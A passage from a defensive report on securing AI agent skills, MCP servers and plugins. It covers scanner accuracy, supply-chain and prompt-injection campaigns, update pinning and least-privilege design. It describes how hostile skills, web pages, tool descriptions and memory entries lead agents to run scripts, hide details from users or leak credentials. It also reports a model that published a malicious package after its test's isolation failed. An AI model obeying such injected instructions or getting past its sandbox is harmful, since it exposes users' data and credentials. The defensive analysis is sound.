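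A registry could pair a tool made for code with one made for text to cover both, but the two simple ways of combining their results have limits. If the registry flags a skill whenever either tool does, it gets at least as many false alarms as the noisier tool produces alone. If it flags a skill only when both tools do, it can't catch more malicious skills than the weaker tool catches alone.

One pair of tools, set to flag a skill when either tool did, caught every malicious skill but also flagged every harmless one. Some pairs that flagged a skill only when both tools did raised almost no false alarms, but they caught 5% of the malicious skills or less. Guo and colleagues then added one tool of each kind to Sentry's or Tencent's scanner, which hardly changed the overall balance of precision and recall.

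They argue that combining verdicts can't recover the missing information. Suppose a photo-editing skill has a script that uploads files. A code scanner detects an upload, which is common, and a text scanner finds instructions about photos. Only a tool that considers both would flag that editing a photo on the user's own computer shouldn't require uploading the contents of their documents folder.

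### What the error rates mean for a whole registry

Half the skills in *MalSkillBench* are malicious, but very few are in an ordinary registry. Consider a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. This is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The precision that the registry can expect is

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

where r is the scanner's recall, f is its false-positive rate and π is the share of skills that are malicious, here 0.0016.

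Sentry's full mode would flag 98.4% of the 160 malicious skills, or about 157, and 23.4% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or about 23,400. Fewer than one in 100 flagged skills would be malicious, compared with four in five in the benchmark. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need 3,900 hours to clear the false alarms, or roughly two years of full-time work.

VirusTotal would flag about 35 malicious skills and about 100 harmless ones. One person could check these in a few days, but VirusTotal would miss about 125 other malicious skills.

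The example depends on several assumptions:

- The registry really has 160 malicious skills. The rate from Liu and colleagues is a minimum, so there could be many more.
- Each scanner catches the same share of them as in the benchmark. If they resembled the 703 ClawHub samples instead, VirusTotal would find about 141.
- Harmless skills in the registry resemble the popular ones that Guo and colleagues tested. Less popular skills might cause more false alarms or fewer.
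- VirusTotal's false-positive rate is one in 1,000. With just four false alarms observed, ordinary sampling error alone would allow anything from about 27 to 255 per 100,000 skills.

The share of Sentry's flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, about 36% of the flags would be correct, and reviewing them would be worthwhile.

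Testing on a collection in which half the skills are malicious can also make a useful option look bad. Guo and colleagues tried flagging a skill only when Sentry's or Tencent's scanner agreed with both a package scanner and a prompt-injection defence. Recall fell to about 36%, so the combination scored badly, but the false-positive rate fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%. In the example registry, the combination would find about 58 malicious skills and raise between 1,200 and 1,600 false alarms. A small review team might well prefer that to Sentry's 23,400 false alarms, although the combination would still miss most of the attacks.

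A registry could automatically block skills that match known malware, since those matches are rarely wrong, and use a more sensitive scanner to decide which skills people should review first. Chen and colleagues suggest a faster sequence, in which fixed rules check every skill and a language model checks only the few that look suspicious. Their rules can process about 140 skills a second, while a model manages roughly one. But the rules missed seven of 12 prompt injections, and the model, which might have caught them, would never check a skill that had passed the rules.

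### Newer detectors

Scanner developers have made progress on false alarms since the *MalSkillBench* test. Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite for small language models that an organisation can run itself, without sending private code to an outside company. Because a small model easily loses track of a large skill, SkillLite uses ordinary programs to collect the suspicious parts, along with the file each came from and the surrounding lines. The model separately reads SKILL.md to work out what the skill is for and which abilities it should need, then compares this with the collected evidence.

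In a test on a different set of skills, SkillLite's recall was 96.1%. Without the step that works out each skill's purpose, recall fell to 29.2% because the small model became too conservative and labelled few skills malicious.

The next table applies the registry example to SkillLite and SkillWard, another scanner that Ou and colleagues tested on *MalSkillBench*. The rows for Sentry and VirusTotal use Guo and colleagues' results, so differences in the language models may explain some of the gaps.

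| Scanner | Malicious skills found, of 160 | False alarms | False alarms per malicious skill found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 157 | 23,400 | 149 |
| SkillLite | 139 | 5,100 | 37 |
| SkillWard | 97 | 800 | 8 |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 3 |

SkillWard did far worse on real attacks than its results here suggest. When Ou and colleagues tested the scanners on the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, SkillWard caught 7.1% of them. SkillLite caught 73.7%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Most of its errors were malicious skills whose sensitive actions seemed to fit their stated purpose. It took about 27 seconds per skill on *MalSkillBench*, so one machine would need about a month to scan 100,000 skills.

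Mecca and colleagues question whether scanners should be judged on whether they flag malicious skills. A scanner might flag a malicious skill because of a harmless command and miss the actual attack, and most tests would count that as a success. In their system, SkillSecurer, one AI agent inserts an attack into a normal skill and records exactly what it changed. A second agent inspects the skill, and a verifier checks whether the second agent found that change. Using Claude Sonnet 5, the second agent found the inserted attack in all 345 cases. No other scanner in the comparison found them all.

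This is a strong result for attacks that another program inserted into known skills, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate. SkillSecurer flagged 17.6% of 954 popular skills from skills.sh. It looks for careless mistakes as well as hostile instructions, and the researchers triggered real incidents with some of the flagged skills. Many of the warnings were therefore useful, but they don't separate attackers from careless developers. SkillSecurer also proposes a correction for each problem, which an honest developer could accept and a registry could request before listing the skill.

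### Malicious skills in registries that already scan

Tests on prepared collections do not show how well scanning works in practice. Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. A third reviewer settled disagreements. About 90% of the confirmed skills stole data.

Of the 400 skills, 262 came from three registries that already scanned their skills or said they did: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and seven from skills.sh. Nobody had publicly reported these skills before. But the researchers collected ClawHub's skills partly from an archive and don't say when each one first appeared, so some may date from before ClawHub began scanning. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper came out.

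In its test, MalSkills flagged 5% of harmless skills. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the seven registries, but reviewers rejected only 220 of its flags. One possible reason is that the test used popular skills, which may do more things that look risky. Reviewers confirmed 91% of the flags on ClawHub but only 46% of those elsewhere. Nobody reviewed the skills MalSkills passed, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

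The timing is clearer for the five skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub between February and May 2026. After the first reports of malicious skills in February, ClawHub had begun scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. Two of the five skills reused the fake-prerequisite trick and targeted users of the trading site TradingView. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. They used a new server and a new malicious program, which may have kept them from matching known files.

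Another of the five exploited a limit on what the scanners would process. The security company JFrog had reported this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, and its audit page showed a pass. A registry can prevent this kind of evasion by holding back any skill that its scanners can't read in full. It also needs someone to check public reports against its listings, which would have caught this skill two months earlier without new technology.

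The remaining two, the financial adviser and the cryptocurrency pool described earlier, contained little that an antivirus engine could recognise. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them, and on June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that scanning missed some attacks but not how often.

Attackers have also begun to hide instructions from the people who review skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Some of the malicious ones contained text that a model would read but a person might not notice. Reviewers therefore need to see exactly the text that the agent will receive. The submitted skills are not a random sample of any registry, so the share that were malicious would not reliably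 show how common such skills are.

Malicious skills can pass security audits, as a campaign that the company AIR Security named TrojanPony shows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes copies of popular coding skills that attackers had been publishing since July. Each included a genuine, digitally signed program that loaded a malicious file placed beside it. On November 26, AIR Security counted 487 affected public code repositories, most of them copies of the malicious skills. One skill was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three separate security audits. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so its engines had not scanned them there.

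The malicious file in that case was in the package, but a skill can also direct the agent to an outside web page for its setup instructions. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR used this method to get a test skill past every scanner it tried.

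## Controlling updates and withdrawing bad extensions

A reviewer approves an extension as it stands on one day, but people may keep using it for months. What the agent later reads and runs can differ from what the reviewer approved for three reasons:

- The publisher changes the package.
- The package stays the same, but it has the agent fetch outside content that someone has changed.
- The agent's own software installs a version other than the approved one.

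### Clean extensions that turned malicious

Zenity Labs found that the Paperclip skills described earlier were harmless at first and only later began stealing credentials. On July 2, 2026, the attacker copied the entire Paperclip project, including its useful skills, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5, when one listing already showed 2,264 installs. Their files were identical to the originals, so a reviewer who read them that day would have found nothing malicious.

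On July 6, the attacker added hostile code elsewhere in the project but did not change the skill files. Five days later, they put identical copies of a set-up document in seven locations, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. By then, skills.sh showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. Because agents load skills in stages, an agent opened the set-up document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills sent the agent to another skill, which pointed to the document. Anyone checking an update therefore has to read every file in the folder and follow any references to other skills, even if SKILL.md looks harmless.

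TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty packages whose names had been reserved, apparently for future attacks. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in an empty package.

MCP servers can change in the same way. A developer copied the official MCP server of the email service Postmark and published the copy as postmark-mcp on npm, a public index of JavaScript software. According to Koi, 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. Each email still reached its intended recipient, so there was no failure for the agent to report.

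Koi estimated that the package copied between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from 300 organisations. It assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls these figures guesses, and they look high. ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads in total, barely more than Koi's figure for one week, and some users may have installed only the earlier, clean versions.

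An honest publisher's users can also receive a malicious update. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that on May 19, 2026, attackers uploaded to PyPI three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft software component with about 417,000 monthly downloads. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports a similar attack on another legitimate publisher in September.

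A remote MCP server can change without the user receiving a new package, much as an Alexa skill could change on its developer's server after certification. The agent's software could save the tool descriptions that the user approved and ask for approval again if they changed. It still couldn't detect a change to the server's code that didn't change the descriptions.

### A web page that changed behind an unchanged skill

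In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated an attack that required no change to the installed skill. Its test skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. To give the skill credibility, AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars (The Hacker News, 2026). Stars are bookmarks that users give to a whole repository, so after the maintainers accepted the skill a few days later, anyone who looked it up saw the repository's stars. AIR then promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

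The skill directed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had the agent download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. No one else has reported that number, and AIR had a commercial interest in a large figure because it was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is stronger, because anyone can read the skill's file. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, read it and found no malicious line. The file's instructions were to treat the documentation as authoritative, install anything missing and not give the user the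 details. An honest author might write all of that for a new product. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to know where Google keeps Stitch's documentation to notice.

A skill can expose its users to the same risk by accident. Authors often put a made-up web address in an example without checking whether anyone owns it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 agent skills and 359,000 GitHub files, and that they were redirecting some visitors to scams. The skills' authors may only have been careless.

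### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can review one version of an extension and instruct agents to install exactly that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, describes a flaw that defeated this protection in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The flaw affected plugins, which in these agents are packages that can combine skills with other add-ons.

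The agents fetch plugins with Git, which stores successive versions of software. Git gives each saved version, called a commit, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The marketplace records the fingerprint of the commit it reviewed. All four agents requested that commit, but none checked that the files they received belonged to it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

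AIR calls this a zero-click attack. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an installed plugin could change without the user doing anything. But the attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin the victim had installed. AIR argues that this is realistic, and says that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, had been hijacked through their repositories. Those figures, and the claim that Plugin4Shell affected millions of agents, come from AIR itself.

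Trent (2026) writes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that AIR built working demonstrations of the flaw in May and reported it in June. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published its report, and Google retired Gemini CLI without repairing it. Marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs in the software on the user's machine.

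### Hashes, pins, signatures and repeated reviews

The hashes that antivirus tools use to recognise known files can also reveal changes to an approved skill. Suppose a reviewer approves a skill with files f₁, …, fₙ and saves the hash H(fᵢ) of each one. Before loading the skill, the agent's software computes the hashes of the installed files f′ᵢ and requires

H(f′ᵢ) = H(fᵢ) for every i

It also has to check that nobody has added or removed a file. With a modern function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to write a different file with the same hash. Seal, a small project described on samy-blog.pages.dev, works this way. It stores the hashes in one file alongside the user's project and checks them each time before the agent loads the plugin.

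This check would also have caught the switch in Plugin4Shell, as long as the hashes came from the reviewed copy. If a user computed them after the wrong version had arrived, the check would accept that version.

Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version, so a publisher's later changes don't reach the user until someone accepts them. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that plugin updates for Claude Code carried no version pin or content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was then in the main line of its repository. Some marketplaces do record pins, but Plugin4Shell bypassed them.

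Neither a hash nor a pin covers the contents of a web page that the skill directs the agent to read. Suppose the meeting-scheduling skill links to a page of time-zone rules. The hash of SKILL.md covers the page's address but not its contents, so it stays the same if the page's owner replaces the rules with hostile instructions. The approved file still passes the hash check, and the agent follows its link to the unapproved instructions.

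An author could avoid this by copying the page into the skill's folder, where the hash would cover it. The agent's software could also save a hash of the page and stop if the page changed, though every honest correction would then break the skill. Neither option suits content that has to be current, such as flight times.

Signatures remain valid when someone takes over a publisher's account. The Paperclip attacker exploited a related weakness. One of the attacker's PyPI packages came from a public project whose source code looked harmless, but the project's automatic publishing process uploaded a malicious file that had been prepared separately. A record linking the package to that project would have been accurate, but reading the project's source would not have revealed the attack.

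Reviewing every update would probably have worked well against postmark-mcp. Koi found that the malicious version differed from the previous one by a single line, which a reviewer comparing the two could have read in seconds. Repeated reviews would help less against a web page, because its owner can change it after each review.

| Defence | Publisher changes the package | Outside content changes | Client installs another version |
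|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check before loading | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, if the hashes come from the reviewed copy |
| Pin to an exact version | Stops it until someone accepts an update | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it unless the client checks what it received |
| Publisher's signature | Stops outsiders, but not the publisher or a thief with the key | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the other version lacks a valid signature |
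| Review of every update | Stops it if the reviewer notices | Catches only what is on the page during the review | Doesn't stop it |

To cover all three columns, a platform needs hash checks on the user's machine, a review of each new version, and limits on what the agent may fetch and do.

### How quickly bad versions disappear

Removal times vary from hours to weeks, and much of the difference comes from how long it takes someone to notice the attack.

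| Extension or package | Malicious version appeared | Discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|
| durabletask on PyPI | May 19, 2026 | Withdrawn within hours |
| Fake Browser Use package on PyPI | July 13, 2026 | Discovered in under two hours |
| Fake Paperclip package on PyPI | July 20, 2026 | Discovered within an hour |
| postmark-mcp on npm | September 17, 2025 | Public warning on September 26 |
| Paperclip skills on skills.sh | July 11, 2026 | Removed around August 2 |

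The fake PyPI packages and the Paperclip skills came from the same attacker and stole similar data. Amazon's security scanner and a researcher named Kamil Mańkowski reported the packages soon after they appeared on PyPI, an older registry. The skills lasted about three weeks because they took longer to detect. Once Zenity Labs reported them, Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours.

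These times suggest a simple precaution of waiting a day or more before accepting an update. A one-day wait would probably have avoided the three malicious releases on PyPI. Users would have had to wait about nine days to avoid postmark-mcp and more than three weeks to avoid the Paperclip skills. Waiting also delays security fixes, including those for Plugin4Shell, so a platform might let urgent ones through after a quicker human review.

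Even if a malicious package is removed within about an hour, some systems may already have run it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test, after the test's isolation from the internet failed. According to Trent, the package was available for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

Some malicious skills stay available even after researchers have identified them. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub and found that eight of them were still live. An infected skill from the TrojanPony campaign was still on skills.sh on November 29, according to OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026). The file for AIR's test skill was still on GitHub on September 23, three months after AIR publicly explained the skill's purpose.

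### Disabling installed copies and tracing others

Delisting an extension prevents new installations from that listing but doesn't affect copies people already have. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted them, but Koi pointed out that installed copies would continue to forward email. TechRadar also warns users of the Paperclip skills that they have to remove the skills themselves.

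How easily a platform can disable an extension depends on where the extension runs. Amazon relays every request to an Alexa skill, so it can disable the skill by blocking those requests. A registry of agent skills often has no contact with a skill after the user downloads it. To disable installed copies, the agent's software would have to regularly check a list of withdrawn extensions and refuse to load anything on it. Pinning makes such a list more important, because a pin blocks bad updates but also keeps a bad version installed if the user pinned that one.

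Zenity Labs warns that copies of the Paperclip instructions may remain in other repositories, in indexes that collect skills and on users' machines. Because the attacker used the same set-up document in all seven locations, a search for its hash would find every exact copy. It would miss altered copies, so investigators also need to search for details that an attack depends on, such as the address of the attacker's server. Zenity Labs published both hashes and addresses for these searches.

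### Removing hooks and altered memory

Uninstalling an extension may not undo its changes to the agent. Trent describes malware that adds hooks to Claude Code's settings. Hooks are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. The malware's hooks remain after the package that added them is removed.

ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists other hooks that a skill can create, including ones that send data to an outside server each time the agent uses a tool. A skill can also write to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads in every session. Li and colleagues include this kind of persistence in their list of threats, along with changes to the memory that some agents keep between sessions.

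Hostile text in such a file is harder to remove than a malicious program. An antivirus tool can delete a known malicious file, but a hostile sentence in the agent's memory may look like a preference the user once expressed. The safest remedy is to restore the settings and memory from a copy made before the installation. Without that copy, someone has to read through the settings and memory or clear them.

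A sensible order for cleaning up is:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network, so that hooks and hidden programs can't continue to send data.
2. Save the extension's files and the relevant logs, which will help show what ran and what left the machine.
3. Remove the extension and anything it installed, then restore the agent's hooks, settings, standing instructions and memory. If a malicious program ran, reinstalling the whole system is safer.
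4. Use a different, clean device to cancel every password and key that the extension could have reached, and create new ones.

Credentials should be replaced after the malicious program is stopped, because a program that is still stealing them could take the replacements too. For the Paperclip campaign, Zenity Labs advises users to treat the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious program ran. It advises those who only installed or used a skill to investigate, and to replace the credentials unless they can rule out that the program ran. There can be many to replace, since the program checked 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine for login keys, cloud accounts, database passwords and similar secrets.

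In other cases, the exposed credentials may not be on the machine. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advises users to replace any credentials they sent through postmark-mcp and to search their email logs for the hidden copies.

Stolen keys can also turn the victim into a source of further attacks. Trent cites an intrusion reported by the security company Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker took over a coding assistant's session at a software company. The assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole access keys once installed. The attacker then spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the company's repositories and poisoned a package the company published.

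### Legal duties to report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, ahead of most of its other requirements. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report any severe incident affecting a product's security, including any that has put malicious code on users' systems or could do so.

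The manufacturer sends its reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the problem is a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available; if it is an incident, the report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

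A company that sells an agent or a commercial extension in the EU would probably count as a manufacturer. The duty would seem to apply if someone stole the company's publishing account and used it to send out a malicious update. A researcher's demonstration of a flaw such as Plugin4Shell doesn't trigger the duty unless attackers are also exploiting the flaw.

The Act fits malicious skills from strangers less well. It places the reporting duty on the product's manufacturer, who in the Paperclip campaign was the attacker. It also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, which probably describes many skills. A registry that lists a malicious skill isn't clearly its manufacturer, so the Act may not require the registry to report finding and removing it.

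A company that installed the extension may still have to report the breach. If postmark-mcp copied emails containing customers' personal data, the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, would normally require the company to notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The company would be exempt only if the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, which would be hard to argue if the emails contained password resets or invoices.

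## Limiting what an installed extension can do

Name checks, tests and scanners all miss some malicious extensions, and a harmless extension can become malicious after an update. Platforms therefore also have to plan for malicious extensions that users have already installed, and the damage these can do depends on what they can access.

### From a developer's server to the user's laptop

Suppose a hostile author wrote the meeting-scheduling extension. If it were an original Alexa skill, it would run on the author's server and receive only the requests that matched its intents, some information about the device, and any data or linked account the user had given it access to. It could give the user false information or prompt them aloud for protected data, but it couldn't open a file on their laptop.

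If the extension were an agent skill on that laptop, its script would usually have the user's own access. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer security term "ambient authority" for this arrangement, in which nobody has to authorise the skill's use of each password or key.

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. For the scheduling skill, the difference is large:

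| Resource | Ordinary installation on a laptop | What scheduling requires |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file the user can open | The skill's own folder |
| Network | Any address | The calendar service |
| Credentials | Every key stored where the user can read it | Use of one calendar account |
| Commands | Any program the user can run | The bundled script |
| Other extensions | Every tool loaded in the agent | None |

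### Enforcing the shorter list

A skill's author could use the header to declare the access listed in the right-hand column, and a user could read the declaration before installing the skill. The declaration helps only if other software enforces it, since a hostile author can declare only calendar access and still write a script that reads passwords.

Limits are hardest to enforce on a skill's text. When an agent follows SKILL.md, the model makes the tool calls, and the skill's text shares the context window with everything else. In the Invariant Labs experiment with two MCP servers, the hostile addition tool never ran, yet its description changed where a trusted tool sent email. Restricting the addition tool would not have stopped the attack, because the email tool already had the permission the attacker needed. The agent's software therefore has to limit what the whole session can do once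 it has loaded untrusted text.

Scripts are easier to confine because the operating system can enforce the limits. A file sandbox gives a script access only to chosen folders. A network sandbox allows connections only to approved addresses, often by routing traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. A platform needs both, because a script with unrestricted network access can send out anything it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can add a hook to the agent's settings that runs its commands later, perhaps outside the sandbox.

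Network sandboxes can leak data through the traffic they allow. Unit 42 got data out of the code interpreter sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, by using DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, so data can escape a sandbox that blocks web traffic but allows lookups. Data can also leave through an approved address. Calendar services send invitations to outsiders, so a hostile scheduling skill could put stolen text in a meeting's description and invite the skill's author.

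Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents the script from stealing them. The script sends its calendar request without a key, and a proxy adds the key if the request is for a permitted action on the right service. The script can still misuse the calendar while it runs. In October 2025, Anthropic described a proxy like this that keeps the user's GitHub credentials away from the agent in the web version of Claude Code.

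If a program must hold a credential, one that expires within hours is safer than a permanent one because a thief has less time to use it. Expiry doesn't restrict what the thief can do with the credential before then.

If each agent has its own identity, a company can grant or cancel one agent's access without affecting the others. On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced a service that will give every agent, and every helper agent it starts, its own credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* found no date for general availability, and warns that an agent with its own identity still has broad access if its role is broad. Amazon also previewed Greenlight, which turns a company's written rules into fixed checks that an agent can't skip, though KBY Technologies points out that a strictly enforced rule can still be wrong.

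### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Limits on individual resources can still allow a dangerous combination. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through injected text: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

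Meta published a broader version in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. It considers whether, during one session, an agent

- processes untrustworthy input (*a*),
- has access to sensitive systems or private data (*b*), and
- can change things or communicate externally (*c*).

If each letter is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, an agent working unsupervised should satisfy

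a + b + c ≤ 2

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. Meta's third property covers deleting files and placing orders as well as sending data out, so the rule addresses more than data theft.

Now take an agent that uses the scheduling skill to read incoming invitations, look up related emails and book meetings. It has all three properties, and removing any of them has a cost:

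| Property removed | Revised setup | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent uses a skill from a trusted author and reads only the user's own requests | Automatic handling of outsiders' invitations |
| Private data | The agent sees only which hours are free | Bookings that take account of emails or the subject of other meetings |
| Changes and communication | The agent drafts entries without internet access, and the user sends them | Automatic booking |

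The rule in the first row is harder to follow than it looks, because a skill from a stranger is itself untrustworthy input. An agent that loads one already has one of the two properties it is allowed. By this reading, most agents with skills from a public registry break the rule once they can both read private files and reach the internet.

Coding agents often have all three properties, because they read files from many sources. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding tool, Kiro. An attacker could place crafted content in a project folder. When the user opened the folder and messaged the agent, the agent would send out sensitive data.

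An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still do harm. If it reads strangers' comments and posts publicly, an attacker could make it post a scam even though it has no access to private data. The rule also addresses attacks that work by manipulating the model. A hostile script doesn't need to do that, only to reach private data and have a way to send it out. Scripts therefore need a sandbox even when the agent satisfies the rule.

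### How one AgentCore agent exposed the others

Companies often keep a platform's default permissions. On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs showed how much those defaults mattered on AgentCore. AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which keeps the agents' programs and files separate. Inside that machine, a metadata service issues temporary credentials for the agent's role, which defines what the agent can do in the company's Amazon account.

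In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch the credentials from the metadata service and send them to an outside server, and it did. The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could continue the attack from their own computer without using the agent again.

The default role wasn't limited to the agent that held it. It covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and region, and the researchers used it to

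- list the other agents and download their source code,
- call internal agents that were never meant to be public,
- read users' private conversations, and
- retrieve access keys for connected services.

They also wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, instructing each agent to fetch a page the attacker controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. These entries would remain after the stolen credentials expired, which would happen within hours. Persistent memory is also a problem for the Rule of Two, which counts properties within one session, because text that an attacker plants in one session can influence a later session with different abilities.

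Zenity Labs started its attack with a chat message, but a script in a malicious skill could have had an advantage because it would not have needed to persuade the model to do anything. According to Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, Amazon's documentation warns that any code inside the virtual machine can retrieve the role's credentials.

Amazon made two changes. From February 14, 2026, newly deployed agents used a version of the metadata service that requires the caller to obtain a token and present it with the request. This blocks tools that can send only simple web requests, but not programs that can complete both steps. The more important change was to the default role's broad permissions, which Zenity Labs had reported on January 12 and found unchanged on June 22. By September 29, the role no longer let an agent call other agents, read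 private conversations or retrieve stored secrets.

Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability, and told reporters that the research described expected and documented behaviour. Its guidance is to give an agent's role no more privileges than the users who call the agent have. Amazon has a point about the credentials, since cloud programs routinely get them this way. But the broad role let an attacker who compromised one agent compromise all of them, and Amazon fixed most of what Zenity Labs had criticised by narrowing it. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the method by real attackers.

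Unit 42 had already reported a similar problem to Amazon in November 2025. AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up a new agent automatically, created roles that could read and alter every other agent's memory. It isn't clear whether Zenity Labs tested the same role. Amazon added a warning to its documentation and told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 published its findings on April 8, 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. The warning protects only customers who read it and write a narrower role themselves, which is the kind of work people use a starter toolkit to avoid.

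Narrow roles also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports separate flaws in AgentCore's developer software that could let attackers run commands in sandboxes and reach credentials. The role would again limit what an attacker could do with those credentials.

### Skills that leak credentials by accident

Least privilege also protects users from honest developers' mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured how often skills expose secrets such as passwords and keys. They randomly sampled 10% of the skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, and searched the text and code of these 17,022 skills for signs that they handled credentials. This left 3,156 candidates.

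The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake credentials, marked so that they could be traced. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read. Three researchers reviewed by hand the 1,427 cases that showed a possible leak. They confirmed 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these malicious and attributed the leaks in the other 437 to carelessness. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had roughly 4,400 skills with careless leaks in February 2026.

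The most common mistake was printing a secret. Developers often print a program's internal values while testing it, and 352 of the careless skills still did this after publication. An ordinary program's output might appear only on the developer's screen, but a skill's output goes into the model's context window. One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gave access to the user's account and the token for renewing that access.

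Printing a key into the context window makes it vulnerable to injected instructions, although printing alone doesn't give it to an attacker. A web page that the agent reads later could contain an instruction to repeat the key, and any tool that contacts outside systems could then be used to send it to the attacker. If a proxy held the key, the skill couldn't print it. Otherwise, the agent's software could search a script's output for known keys and remove them before the model receives the text.

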